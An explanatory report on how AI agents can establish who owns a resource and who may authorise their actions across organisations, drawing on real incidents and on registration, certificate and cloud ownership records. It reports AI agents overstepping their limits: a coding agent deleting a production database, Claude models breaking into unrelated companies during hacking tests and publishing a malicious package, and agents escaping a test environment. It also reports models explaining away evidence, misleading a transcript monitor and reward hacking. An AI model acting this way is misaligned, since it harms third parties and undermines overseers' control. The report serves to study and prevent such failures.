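# How AI agents can establish who owns a resource and who may instruct them across organisations

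## What do ownership and authority mean when an agent works across organisations?

An AI agent, as companies now use the term, is a large language model inside a program that lets it act. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out using tools such as a web browser, a database connection or an email account, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the difference between using an agent and simply asking a model a question. Agents write code and answer customers, and some already deal with other companies. Pactum's software, for example, negotiates with suppliers for Walmart within preset limits.

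An agent's user usually states a goal and lets the agent choose the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that two routes to the same goal can use different resources and services, so permission for one route might not cover the other. Whether the agent has permission must therefore be decided again at nearly every step. When a step uses another company's system, the user may not have the authority to give that permission.

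### The basic terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. Anyone else whose messages reach the agent, such as a supplier's sales staff or the author of a web page it reads, is a *non-principal*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines "principal" more broadly, as any entity whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability bears on an action, including the agents themselves and the services they call. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes the party that gives instructions from the software that carries them out.

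A *resource* is anything an agent can read, change or use, such as a server, file, account or database. The *resource owner* is the party entitled to permit or refuse a given action on it. A resource can have different owners for different actions. For example, one party may control who can read a file while another controls who can delete it.

In this field, "owner" can also mean the person or team who answers for an agent's conduct. Kalyanasundaram uses the word this way in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* when he insists that every agent needs an owner. That person or team may not own any of the resources the agent accesses.

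*Authority* is the right to permit or order an action. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, Bucci and Lu trace authority to a role, a contract, a legal instrument or a legally recognised relationship such as that of parent and child. They add that no automated system generates its own authority, so an agent has only the authority that someone passed on to it.

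*Authentication* means checking that a party is who it claims to be, and *authorisation* means deciding whether that party may carry out a particular action on a particular resource. An authenticated agent can still lack authorisation. Surapani and colleagues note that it may hold a valid *token* (a digital credential that a service checks before it allows an action) but lack enough delegated authority for the specific request.

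In *delegation*, one party grants another the authority to act for it, within stated limits. The *scope* of the grant is the set of actions, resources and times it covers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several forms of delegation. A full delegation lets the agent act for the delegator without constraint, while a scoped one covers only some of the delegator's actions or resources. A conditional delegation holds only in stated circumstances, such as when the data is in the European Union. A depth-bounded delegation limits how many times the authority may be passed on.

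Successive grants of authority form a *delegation chain* from the resource owner to the agent that finally acts. Authority can shrink along the chain but cannot grow, so an agent that works for a user may do no more than that user may. Having a right also doesn't necessarily include being free to pass it on. For example, a clerk who may sign orders up to a certain sum does not automatically have the right to let a colleague or a piece of software sign them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions", which are rules on which permissions a delegator may grant to others.

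### Ability is not authority

Someone with a working password to a database can delete it even if they aren't allowed to. For example, the company might have given them the password only to run the monthly backup.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, the private area where developers test code, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched unrelated files, found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, and used it to delete the database and the backups stored beside it in nine seconds. The newest surviving backup was three months old.

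PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane's complaint that nobody had warned him it carried "blanket authority across the entire Railway GraphQL API", the interface through which programs control a Railway account. In the terms set out above, the token carried blanket *ability* rather than authority, because no one at PocketOS had given the agent the right to delete production data. Railway's system accepted the command anyway, because the token was genuine and its permissions included deletion.

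PocketOS owned the data and ran the agent, so the case shows that clear ownership doesn't settle what an agent has authority to do, even inside one company. Bucci and Lu describe the general pattern in which systems with missing or incomplete access controls do whatever they are able to do, rather than only what they are permitted to do. Professional norms and the risk of losing their job give an employee who finds a master key reasons to leave it alone, but someone has to build that restraint into software.

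### Three questions and a test

Before an agent acts on something that may not belong to its principal, three things need an answer:

1. Whose resource is it?
2. Who may instruct the agent?
3. Does that person's authority cover this action here?

Most writing on agent identity concentrates on the agent and its authority rather than on who owns the resource. Kalyanasundaram, for example, frames the problem as "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits?", which leaves out ownership. Inside one company the omission matters little, because an administrator has usually settled the question already by setting access rules for each folder and database. Between companies, there may be no administrator who can do this.

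The questions also require different kinds of proof. A signed message can show that an instruction came from a particular manager, which is proof of identity. A record in the company's systems can show that the manager gave the task to the agent, which is proof of delegation. Neither shows that the manager had the right to decide what happens to the resource, and a login system is less likely to prove that than identity or delegation.

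The three questions combine into one test. It is a working device, and no standard or statute contains it in these words:

> An action is authorised when a valid delegation chain links the agent to each party whose consent the action needs, and each chain's scope covers the action, the resource and the time.

Each part of the test can fail separately. In the PocketOS case, the action was outside the token's scope, because the company had issued the token for managing domains.

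One task contains many actions, and "that action" covers only one of them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a recipient outside the company. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records, permission to disclose them to any outside service that processes them, and authority to share the draft for review. Delivery has to meet conditions on content and recipient. A right to read a document does not include a right to transmit it, so the assistant can pass the test when it reads the records and fail it when it sends them to an outside service.

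An agent's authority can change while it is carrying out a task. Reid and colleagues imagine a procurement agent with authority to spend up to $20,000, which negotiates with a seller's agent over several days. During the negotiation, its principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000 that it no longer has authority to make. Checking more often reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it because, as Bucci and Lu observe, a principal can withdraw a grant at the very moment an agent acts on it.

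The test requires a list of the parties whose consent the action needs, and that list has to come from law, contracts and the rules of the platform that hosts the resource. The test also defines when an action is authorised, which an agent may be unable to find out. An agent may have every permission it needs but no way to show it, or it may hold extensive credentials but lack the consent of an owner it doesn't know about.

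### A shared bucket

An invented case, to which later sections return, shows how quickly the list of parties grows. A manufacturer buys parts from a supplier. The two companies exchange price lists through a cloud storage bucket, a kind of online folder, and both write files to it. One day the buyer's procurement manager tells the company's agent to delete the outdated price files. The agent has a working credential for the bucket, and the delete command would succeed. Several parties might have a say:

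- **The procurement manager** gave the instruction. Buying parts is plainly the manager's job. Destroying records of past prices may or may not be.
- **The buyer**, as a company, may have rules on how long it keeps commercial records, and those rules would bind the manager too.
- **The supplier** wrote some of the files. A list that the buyer considers outdated might be the supplier's evidence of what it was entitled to charge in March.
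- **The cloud provider** runs the storage, sets the terms of service and fixes what the word "owner" means inside its own system.

The provider's rules can affect who owns a resource. On S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a file's owner depends on a setting. AWS's *Controlling ownership of objects and disabling ACLs for your bucket* lists three options. By default, the bucket owner automatically owns everything in the bucket. Under the "object writer" option, the account that uploaded a file owns it. Under the third option, the bucket owner owns new files if the uploading account attaches a particular permission to them.

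Under the "object writer" option, a bucket owner who tries to open a file uploaded from another account can get an "Access Denied" error until the uploader grants permission, as AWS's *Why can't I access an object that was uploaded* explains. Two identical price lists in two similar buckets can therefore have different owners in Amazon's sense of the word. Ownership in this sense governs control of the file on Amazon's machines and does not change what the buyer and the supplier have promised each other.

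We can't decide this case yet without knowing the bucket's setting, the terms of the supply contract, the extent of the manager's job and what "outdated" meant. The agent has only one sentence from the manager and a working credential.

### What disappears at the organisational boundary

If the buyer's purchasing and finance teams were the only users of that bucket, someone could settle the matter in an afternoon. The study by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, helps explain why involving a second company changes so much. It sorts agent deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance shared by any two agents that interact. The tiers show which ways of checking authority are still available, but they don't determine who owns a file, and an ownership problem can arise even with a single agent.

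Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. It can keep one directory of its people and agents and one system that records who may do what, with both fully accessible to its administrators. An administrator could look up which department uploaded a price file and what the manager's role allows, and if purchasing and finance disagreed, they would have a common boss. Companies still get this wrong. Reid and colleagues describe agents that act through an account shared by several people, so nobody can tell afterwards on whose authority an agent acted. But they judge that mature standards already contain the technology to close such gaps.

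Under **federated governance**, several organisations run agents under an agreed set of rules, which they write together or accept from a platform such as a marketplace. No administrator controls the whole system, and there is no common directory unless the participants build one, because each company's identity records and logs cover only that company. The buyer can confirm that its own manager works in procurement, but if a clerk at the supplier replies that deleting the files is fine, the buyer cannot confirm by itself that the clerk may agree to that on the supplier's behalf.

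At this tier, even shared terms become unreliable. A data field labelled "authorised" can mean one thing to the company that fills it in and another to the company that reads it. Mistakes are also harder to repair, because a company cannot on its own reverse a deal its agent has made or take back data its agent has passed to another company. The rulebook still applies, though, and the companies have a contract to consult and some process for resolving disputes.

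In **open environments**, there is no shared rulebook either. No common body vouches for the counterparties an agent meets, and no party has the authority to require everyone to have an identity. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but an agent that someone runs on their own machine has no comparable issuer, and an agent that cheats can return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

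Technical standards for portable credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer to give such credentials meaning, and no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. They advise anyone who deploys an agent in these conditions to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

A company can move from one tier to another without deciding to. A portal that it built for human suppliers leaves the singular tier when a supplier starts using an agent to access it. The boundary can also run within a company, since Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, down to a division or a team. When each firm has an agent and the two firms have a contract, the shared bucket belongs in the federated tier. If the supplier then lets a subcontractor's agent write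 to the bucket without telling anyone, it will start to accumulate files whose author appears in neither company's directory.

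## What has happened when agents misjudged who owned a target?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with their work. In several cases, the agents had concluded that those systems were legitimate targets. The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six ended with a model inside a real organisation's systems without permission. Four of those runs hit the same organisation, so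 Anthropic counted three incidents. A different model caused each one: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The organiser hides secret information, the "flag", on a machine, and the player has to break in and get it. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag. A realistic-looking target would not have been a clear sign that the model had left the simulation, since designers of these exercises add realistic detail on purpose.

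Anthropic had the right to order an attack on machines that Irregular had built for the exercise, but not on anyone else's. The real organisations had therefore not delegated any authority to the models, directly or through Anthropic, regardless of how the prompt was worded.

Any account of what the models believed about this is partly guesswork. The main evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. Anthropic's researchers also paused copies of the runs to question the model, and replayed key moments with altered evidence. Anthropic reported the results on 9 September in a longer assessment, which changed its view of the incidents.

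### Matching by name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended machine for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live website. It mistook this company for its target, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. The model made the same mistake about the same company in the other three runs.

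The model had two pieces of evidence that the site was part of the exercise. The name matched, and the site responded from the exercise network. But in its chain of thought, the model called it a real website with real users. When researchers questioned copies of the run, the copies answered 89% of the time that this was a real operating company and 75% of the time that the model had authorisation to access the system.

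It thought the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers. When researchers asked it for probabilities, it gave this theory 47% on average. It gave 27% to the site having been built for the exercise, and 25% to the company being real and unconnected to the exercise. It almost never tried to find out whether it was attacking an unconnected company.

Anthropic's researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system. The model acknowledged every time that it did not. The question added no new facts, and the model could have considered it without being prompted. But when the researchers replayed key moments of the run, the model's reasoning mentioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

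They also tested which evidence would have stopped it, by adding one item to the transcript and letting the model carry on from there:

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data on the real site | Altered data, scanned the site or tried to get past its login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
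| A banner on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference because Opus 4.7 already knew that the site belonged to a real company. The model wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to the attack, and only the two notices contradicted that. So an agent that correctly identifies a resource's owner can still be wrong about whether the owner has agreed to its actions.

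The site also contained accounts whose names referred to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. An agent in a later run could easily have taken these accounts as proof that the site belonged to the exercise.

### Treating an unclaimed name as free to use

Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it found setup instructions for new developers. One step was to install a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most software written in Python, but no package of that name existed. The model decided to register the name and publish malicious software under it, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

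The model was right that nobody owned the package name, but the name was only one of the resources involved. PyPI's operators decide what it may host, and each machine that installs a package belongs to somebody. Registering an unclaimed name gives the publisher no rights over those machines.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. The model then entered the live database of one of these companies, which it had not known existed when it published the package. A search for the owner of the package name would have found nobody, and it would not have identified the people whose systems the package reached.

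The same move might have been a good answer if the registry had been a simulated one inside a sealed exercise. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended it as the solution but finds that plausible. However, registering took more effort than most exercises would demand. The model spent most of the session trying to get an email account for the registration, and at one point tried several ways of finding money to pay for a phone number it needed to open one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. It also judged that the model's conduct fell short, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

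### Treating reachability as permission

The internal research model began with a legitimate target, which it accessed through a gateway. The exercise automatically shut that target down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the public internet and spent a long time testing whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. When it found live machines close to its old target on the network, it concluded they were other competitors' targets in the exercise and therefore in scope. The machines belonged to unrelated organisations, and the model broke into one company's systems.

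This reasoning was faulty even if its premise was true. A machine set up for another competitor would have been that competitor's target, and the research model would have had no more reason to attack it than before. The model lacked permission to attack the machine but treated being able to reach it as permission.

Later in the run, the model noticed that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account with no link to the exercise. It also recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack. A cloud account is better evidence of who controls a machine than the machine's network position, and the model drew the right conclusion from it, but only after the break-in.

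The September assessment made the model's decision to stop look more like luck than it had in July, when it seemed the most encouraging moment of the three incidents. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, and it backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. When they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, it never backed off within ten actions. The model might still have stopped later, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was.

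The model's behaviour changed much more when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. In every replay with this instruction, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original exercise had not given it this option.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, began similarly. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times. Eventually it found a stranger's machine it could get into, treated it as part of the exercise, and read one person's private information.

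This model never described its environment as simulated. Its reasoning treated the machines as part of the exercise and included no check of whether it was authorised to attack them. Only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated third party. An agent can therefore treat being able to reach a machine as permission to act on it, without first concluding that its environment is simulated.

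Anthropic had missed this case in July because its first search, which relied on AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts. After finding it, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases of similar severity. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

### Explaining away contrary evidence

Mythos 5 nearly got the answer right. Early in its run, it encountered the registry's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real-world attack and "not okay". It then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet and carried on.

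The model had poor reasons for believing that the situation was staged. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the system clock's 2026 date as proof of staging. After that, it treated even strong evidence against the theory as support for it. When security scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

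Anthropic tested whether the model was unable to recognise evidence that a system was real. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the items to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% for isolated items and 31% while it was actively debating the question. Both models could recognise a real system, but did so much less often partway through a task that depended on the system being fake.

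Working longer did not help Mythos 5 correct itself. Soon after it chose its plan, up to 88% of answers from paused copies acknowledged that their actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero.

Acknowledging that the registry might be real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much either. Researchers replayed the point where it was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the registry was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the registry might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. When it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet, it did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated place to upload it instead. Agents in ordinary work will rarely be told this so plainly.

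A reminder of which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read before acting, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action.

Mythos 5's explanations also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about half.

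### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure would mean that the model itself tends to behave in ways its makers do not want. Anthropic said the models arguably had reason to think their targets were simulated, because they had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. It noted that only the most recent of the three models stopped when it saw that its target was real, but warned against reading much into this because three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

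In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that defence, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic still maintained that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, and that the models had never pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did.

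Paganini (2026), an outside commentator, was less forgiving in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, calling the September document one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major AI laboratory and describing the incidents as a worrying mix of flawed reasoning, harmful actions and weak safeguards.

The operational explanation accounts for how the models reached strangers' systems, but less well for what they did there, especially in the case of Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it knew to be real. An accidental connection also cannot explain a case that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave it internet access.

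But the setup of the exercises did affect how the models behaved. Opus 4.7 mostly held back when something indicated that it lacked permission, and the research model gave up when it had a way to do so. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had listed the systems in scope. The models ran without the filters that accompany Claude's public versions and were under orders to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in an office.

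How far newer models have improved is also unclear. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%, less often than either newer model. The absolute figures may mean little, because the software running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour and a model that called its surroundings fake was this time correct. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in a later test with routine tasks, the newest models misused off-limits resources in about 1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in about 26%.

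Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's examination of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by late November 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers the use of AI in the company's own research and is separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

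### When ownership was not the main problem

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by breaking out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. METR, which also investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked. If so, the attack had little to do with confusion about who owned Hugging Face, and a better way to look up owners would probably not have prevented it.

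Anthropic tested its own models in a simulation of the same attack. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude deliberately trained to "reward hack" (earn a high score by methods the designers did not intend) did so in 38% of runs. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, but the result suggests that the attack came from a model learning to chase a score rather than from a mistake about who owned the target.

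The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which is responsible for Australia's cyber security, described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. ASD connects the case with "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user wanted. An agent looking for the quickest route might still have removed the customer even if it had known that the place belonged to someone else.

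The more important problem in the incident at the Australian Medicare statistics portal was that notice reached the owner, the Australian government, about three months late. Mistaken ownership does not appear to be the main explanation for this incident either.

### Owners who did not notice

Delays of that length also occurred in Anthropic's cases. The earliest incident it disclosed in July dated from April, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached at first had not detected anything. The January incident was not identified until August. An owner who does not know about an intrusion cannot object to it, so an agent should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of permission.

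The *Advisories* of CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, include a warning about similar incidents, issued on 15 October 2026 and rated "critical" in severity. Several AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations had noticed the access, and in every case the developer reported it after an internal review.

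CERT-In says these agents exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks. That could describe an agent that mistook a stranger's system for its target or one that knew whose system it was and went ahead, so the warning cannot show how common mistaken ownership is. The Indian cases also cannot be matched with the known ones. CERT-In did not name the developers, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*. Anthropic has not revealed where the organisations in its July disclosure were, and the locations of three companies that Google's Gemini model reportedly hacked during a security test have not been revealed either.

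Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that the agency advised AI developers and testers to use synthetic targets and block all outgoing network connections except those a task strictly needs. CERT-In wants the network to enforce the block because an instruction to the model is not enough. Anthropic's exercises had relied on such an instruction, and the connection turned out to be open.

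## How can an agent find out who owns a resource?

The internet has no single register of owners. An agent can look up a domain name in one database and a software package in another, but a cloud storage bucket may have no public record. People built these records to route traffic, issue certificates or bill customers, so a record often leads only to a company that supplies the owner, such as the one that sold the domain name or rents out the machine.

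### Registrant, operator and data owner

Suppose the supplier in the shared-bucket example also has a web portal where customers place orders. A marketing agency registered the portal's domain name and still renews it. A software company runs the portal on servers it rents. The order records belong to the supplier.

The agency is the *registrant*, the party that holds the registration of a name or address. The software company is the *operator*, which runs the system. The supplier is the *data owner*, whose contracts or legal rights entitle it to decide what happens to the data. One company can fill all three roles, but an agent can't assume that it does.

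The agent needs permission from different parties for different actions. Only the registrant can approve pointing the domain at another server, and the operator decides whether to restart the portal. Deleting an order requires the supplier's consent, even though the operator's staff could do it in seconds. Public records mostly identify registrants and operators. Evidence about the data owner is usually in a contract.

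### Registration records

An agent trying to find out who owns a domain name can start with its registration record. The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) lets a program retrieve this record in a structured format, either from the registry that keeps the list of names or from the registrar that sold the name. The regional registries that allocate network addresses also use RDAP.

*JSON Responses for the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP)* (Hollenbeck and Newton) defines eleven roles that a person or organisation can have in a record, including the registrant, the registrar, a reseller that handled the sale, a technical contact and a proxy that stands in for somebody else. An agent that assumes the first company name it finds is the owner may have found the registrar or reseller instead.

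The standard also lets servers withhold data. They can mark a record "private" (visible only to users with permission), "removed" (omitted from the answer) or "obscured" (altered so that nobody can easily read it). Two agents with different logins can therefore get different answers to the same question.

Public records rarely identify who registered a domain name. CircleID's *new data on domain name contact availability and privacy* reports a study by Interisle Consulting Group, which found no identifying contact information for nearly 90% of generic top-level domain names. These names have endings such as .com and .org rather than country endings such as .de.

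ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets the rules for generic domains. Its *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires registrars to collect the registrant's name, postal address, phone number and email address. Registrars must redact most of these details where privacy law requires it, and may redact them in other cases for any "commercially reasonable purpose". They don't have to consider whether the registrant is a person or a company. The registrant's country, the registrar's name and the registration date stay public.

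The most useful field for an agent is the registrant's organisation. If the registrant fills it in, the organisation counts as the holder of the domain name, and the person in the record becomes its point of contact. But the field is optional, the registrar may hide it unless the registrant agrees to publish it, and it contains whatever the registrant typed.

A proxy service can mislead an agent more than a blank field, which at least shows that the answer is missing. The service registers the domain in its own name and licenses it to a customer. ICANN's policy requires a registrar that offers its own proxy service to publish that service's full details, so an agent finds a complete and accurate record for a company that plays no part in running the website. Requesting more information may not help. ICANN's *Enforcement of Non-Public Registration Data Disclosure Request Obligations* includes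 a complaint about disclosure that ICANN closed after the registrar confirmed that the proxy's full data was already public.

Resellers cause the opposite problem. Registrars don't have to record them, so the company that sold the domain and manages it for the customer may be missing from the registration record.

An agent's principal can ask a registrar for redacted data, giving its identity, its legal rights and its reasons. The registrar has two business days to acknowledge the request and normally another 30 days to answer, and it can refuse if it explains why. An agent in the middle of a task has a faster option, because the policy requires a registrar that hides a registrant's email address to publish a forwarding address or a web form. The agent can use this to ask the registrant a question without learning who the registrant is, though the registrant might not reply.

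The registration record for a network address often names the cloud company or internet provider that holds the block of addresses, and may not name the customer using the address. When a customer gives up an address, the provider can assign it to someone else. An agent that uses an address it saved last month may therefore reach a stranger's machine, even though the registration record has not changed.

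### Proof of control

A domain's holder can prove that it controls the domain even when the registration record is blank. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue security certificates to websites, do this check millions of times. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, set out the protocol that automates it:

1. The applicant creates a pair of cryptographic keys, opens an account with the authority and requests a certificate for a domain.
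2. The authority sends back a long random value.
3. The applicant combines that value with a fingerprint of its account key. It publishes the result in a file at a fixed location on the website, or publishes a hash of it (a short code computed from the data) in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into network addresses.
4. The authority fetches the file or DNS record and compares it with what it expected.

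The fingerprint prevents an impostor from using the real holder's answer. Without it, an impostor who intercepted the holder's request could submit the same request under its own account and pass the authority's random value to the holder. The holder would publish the value, and the authority would accept the impostor as the holder. An agent that invents its own check, such as asking a counterparty to post a random word on its website, should expect the same attack.

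An applicant that passes has shown "effective control" of the domain at that moment. Barnes and colleagues state that the authority does not have to find out who the applicant is in the real world. They also describe several ways in which someone other than the owner could pass:

- On a **shared server**, an ordinary user may be able to write to the folder where the authority looks for the file.
- A **hosting provider** can answer for any domain whose website or DNS it runs. The protocol has no defence against this, because outsiders can't distinguish the provider's version of the site from the owner's.
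- A **redirect** that sends all unknown addresses on a website to another domain lets whoever controls that other domain answer the challenge.

Abandoned DNS records create a similar risk. Suppose a company points shop.example.com at a cloud service, later closes the service and forgets to delete the DNS record. If the cloud provider lets another customer claim the old service name, that customer controls what appears at shop.example.com and can pass the file check to get a genuine certificate. An agent that looked up example.com would correctly identify the company as the domain's owner, but a stranger would control the subdomain. Ownership of a domain is therefore only moderate evidence about what its subdomains contain.

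### Organisation names in certificates

Every secure website presents a certificate that an agent can examine, but most certificates contain little information about ownership. Barnes and colleagues note that by far the most common type involves only a check that the applicant controls the domain, so it ties the domain to a key without identifying the organisation behind it.

Some certificates include an organisation's name. Before issuing one, the certificate authority checks government records or a reliable third-party database to confirm that the organisation exists, according to the CA/Browser Forum, the group of certificate authorities and browser makers that writes the rules. The authority also contacts the organisation to confirm that the person requesting the certificate is an authorised employee or agent. The name is therefore far better evidence than anything the website's operator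 could have typed into a page.

A certificate that names an organisation is still evidence about the domain. The organisation may have hired another company to run the server, and the data on the server may belong to its customers. Two companies in different places can also lawfully have the same name. An agent that compares only names can repeat the mistake of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Matching the company registration number is safer, if the certificate contains one.

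Certificates can also be out of date. If a company sells a domain, its old certificate stays valid until it expires or the authority revokes it. Many web tools report only whether a certificate is valid, so an agent may have to look for the organisation's name.

### Cloud resources

Anyone who creates a bucket on Amazon's S3 chooses its name and can include another company's name in it. The *account identifier*, a 12-digit number that AWS assigns to each customer account, is harder to fake. Every bucket belongs to one account, so this number identifies the account that controls the bucket.

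To match the account to a company, the agent needs a list from a source it has reason to trust. The buyer in the shared-bucket example can list its own accounts, and the supply contract could list the supplier's. These lists can become outdated when a company opens a new account for a project without telling anyone, or acquires another firm along with its accounts. The account may also belong to a contractor that stores data for a client, in which case even an accurate list identifies the operator rather than the data owner.

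Many companies also label cloud resources with *ownership tags*, such as "owner: purchasing". Unlike the account number, a tag can show which team inside the company is responsible. But anyone with permission to edit tags can write one, and the cloud provider does not check whether it is true. Tags also tend to become outdated when the person who wrote them changes jobs. They are even less useful between companies, because "owner: purchasing" does not show which company's purchasing department it means.

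Under S3's "object writer" setting, a bucket in the buyer's account can contain files owned by the supplier's account, so an agent cannot rely on the account number or the tag to determine who owns each file.

### Code

On GitHub and similar sites, a repository's address includes the name of the account that owns it, which may belong to a person or an organisation. Whoever runs that account controls the repository's settings and decides who may change the code. Rights in the code itself may belong to someone else, such as a contributor's employer, and the licence determines what others may do with it.

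An agent that searches for a repository by name can easily end up at a *fork*, a copy that someone else made and controls. Old links can also lead to a stranger's code. GitHub redirects them after an account is renamed, but a stranger can sometimes register the abandoned account name and create a repository at the same address.

Package registries have their own kinds of ownership. On PyPI, a project's *maintainers* can upload new versions, but only its *owners* can delete the project or invite other people. An agent instructed by a maintainer may have enough authority to publish a release but not to remove one. PyPI's list of names shows who has these powers, but the people on it may not work for the company whose product the package appears to be, and some may have left the project years ago. If a maintainer's email address uses a domain that has expired, whoever buys the domain may be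 able to reset the password and take over the account.

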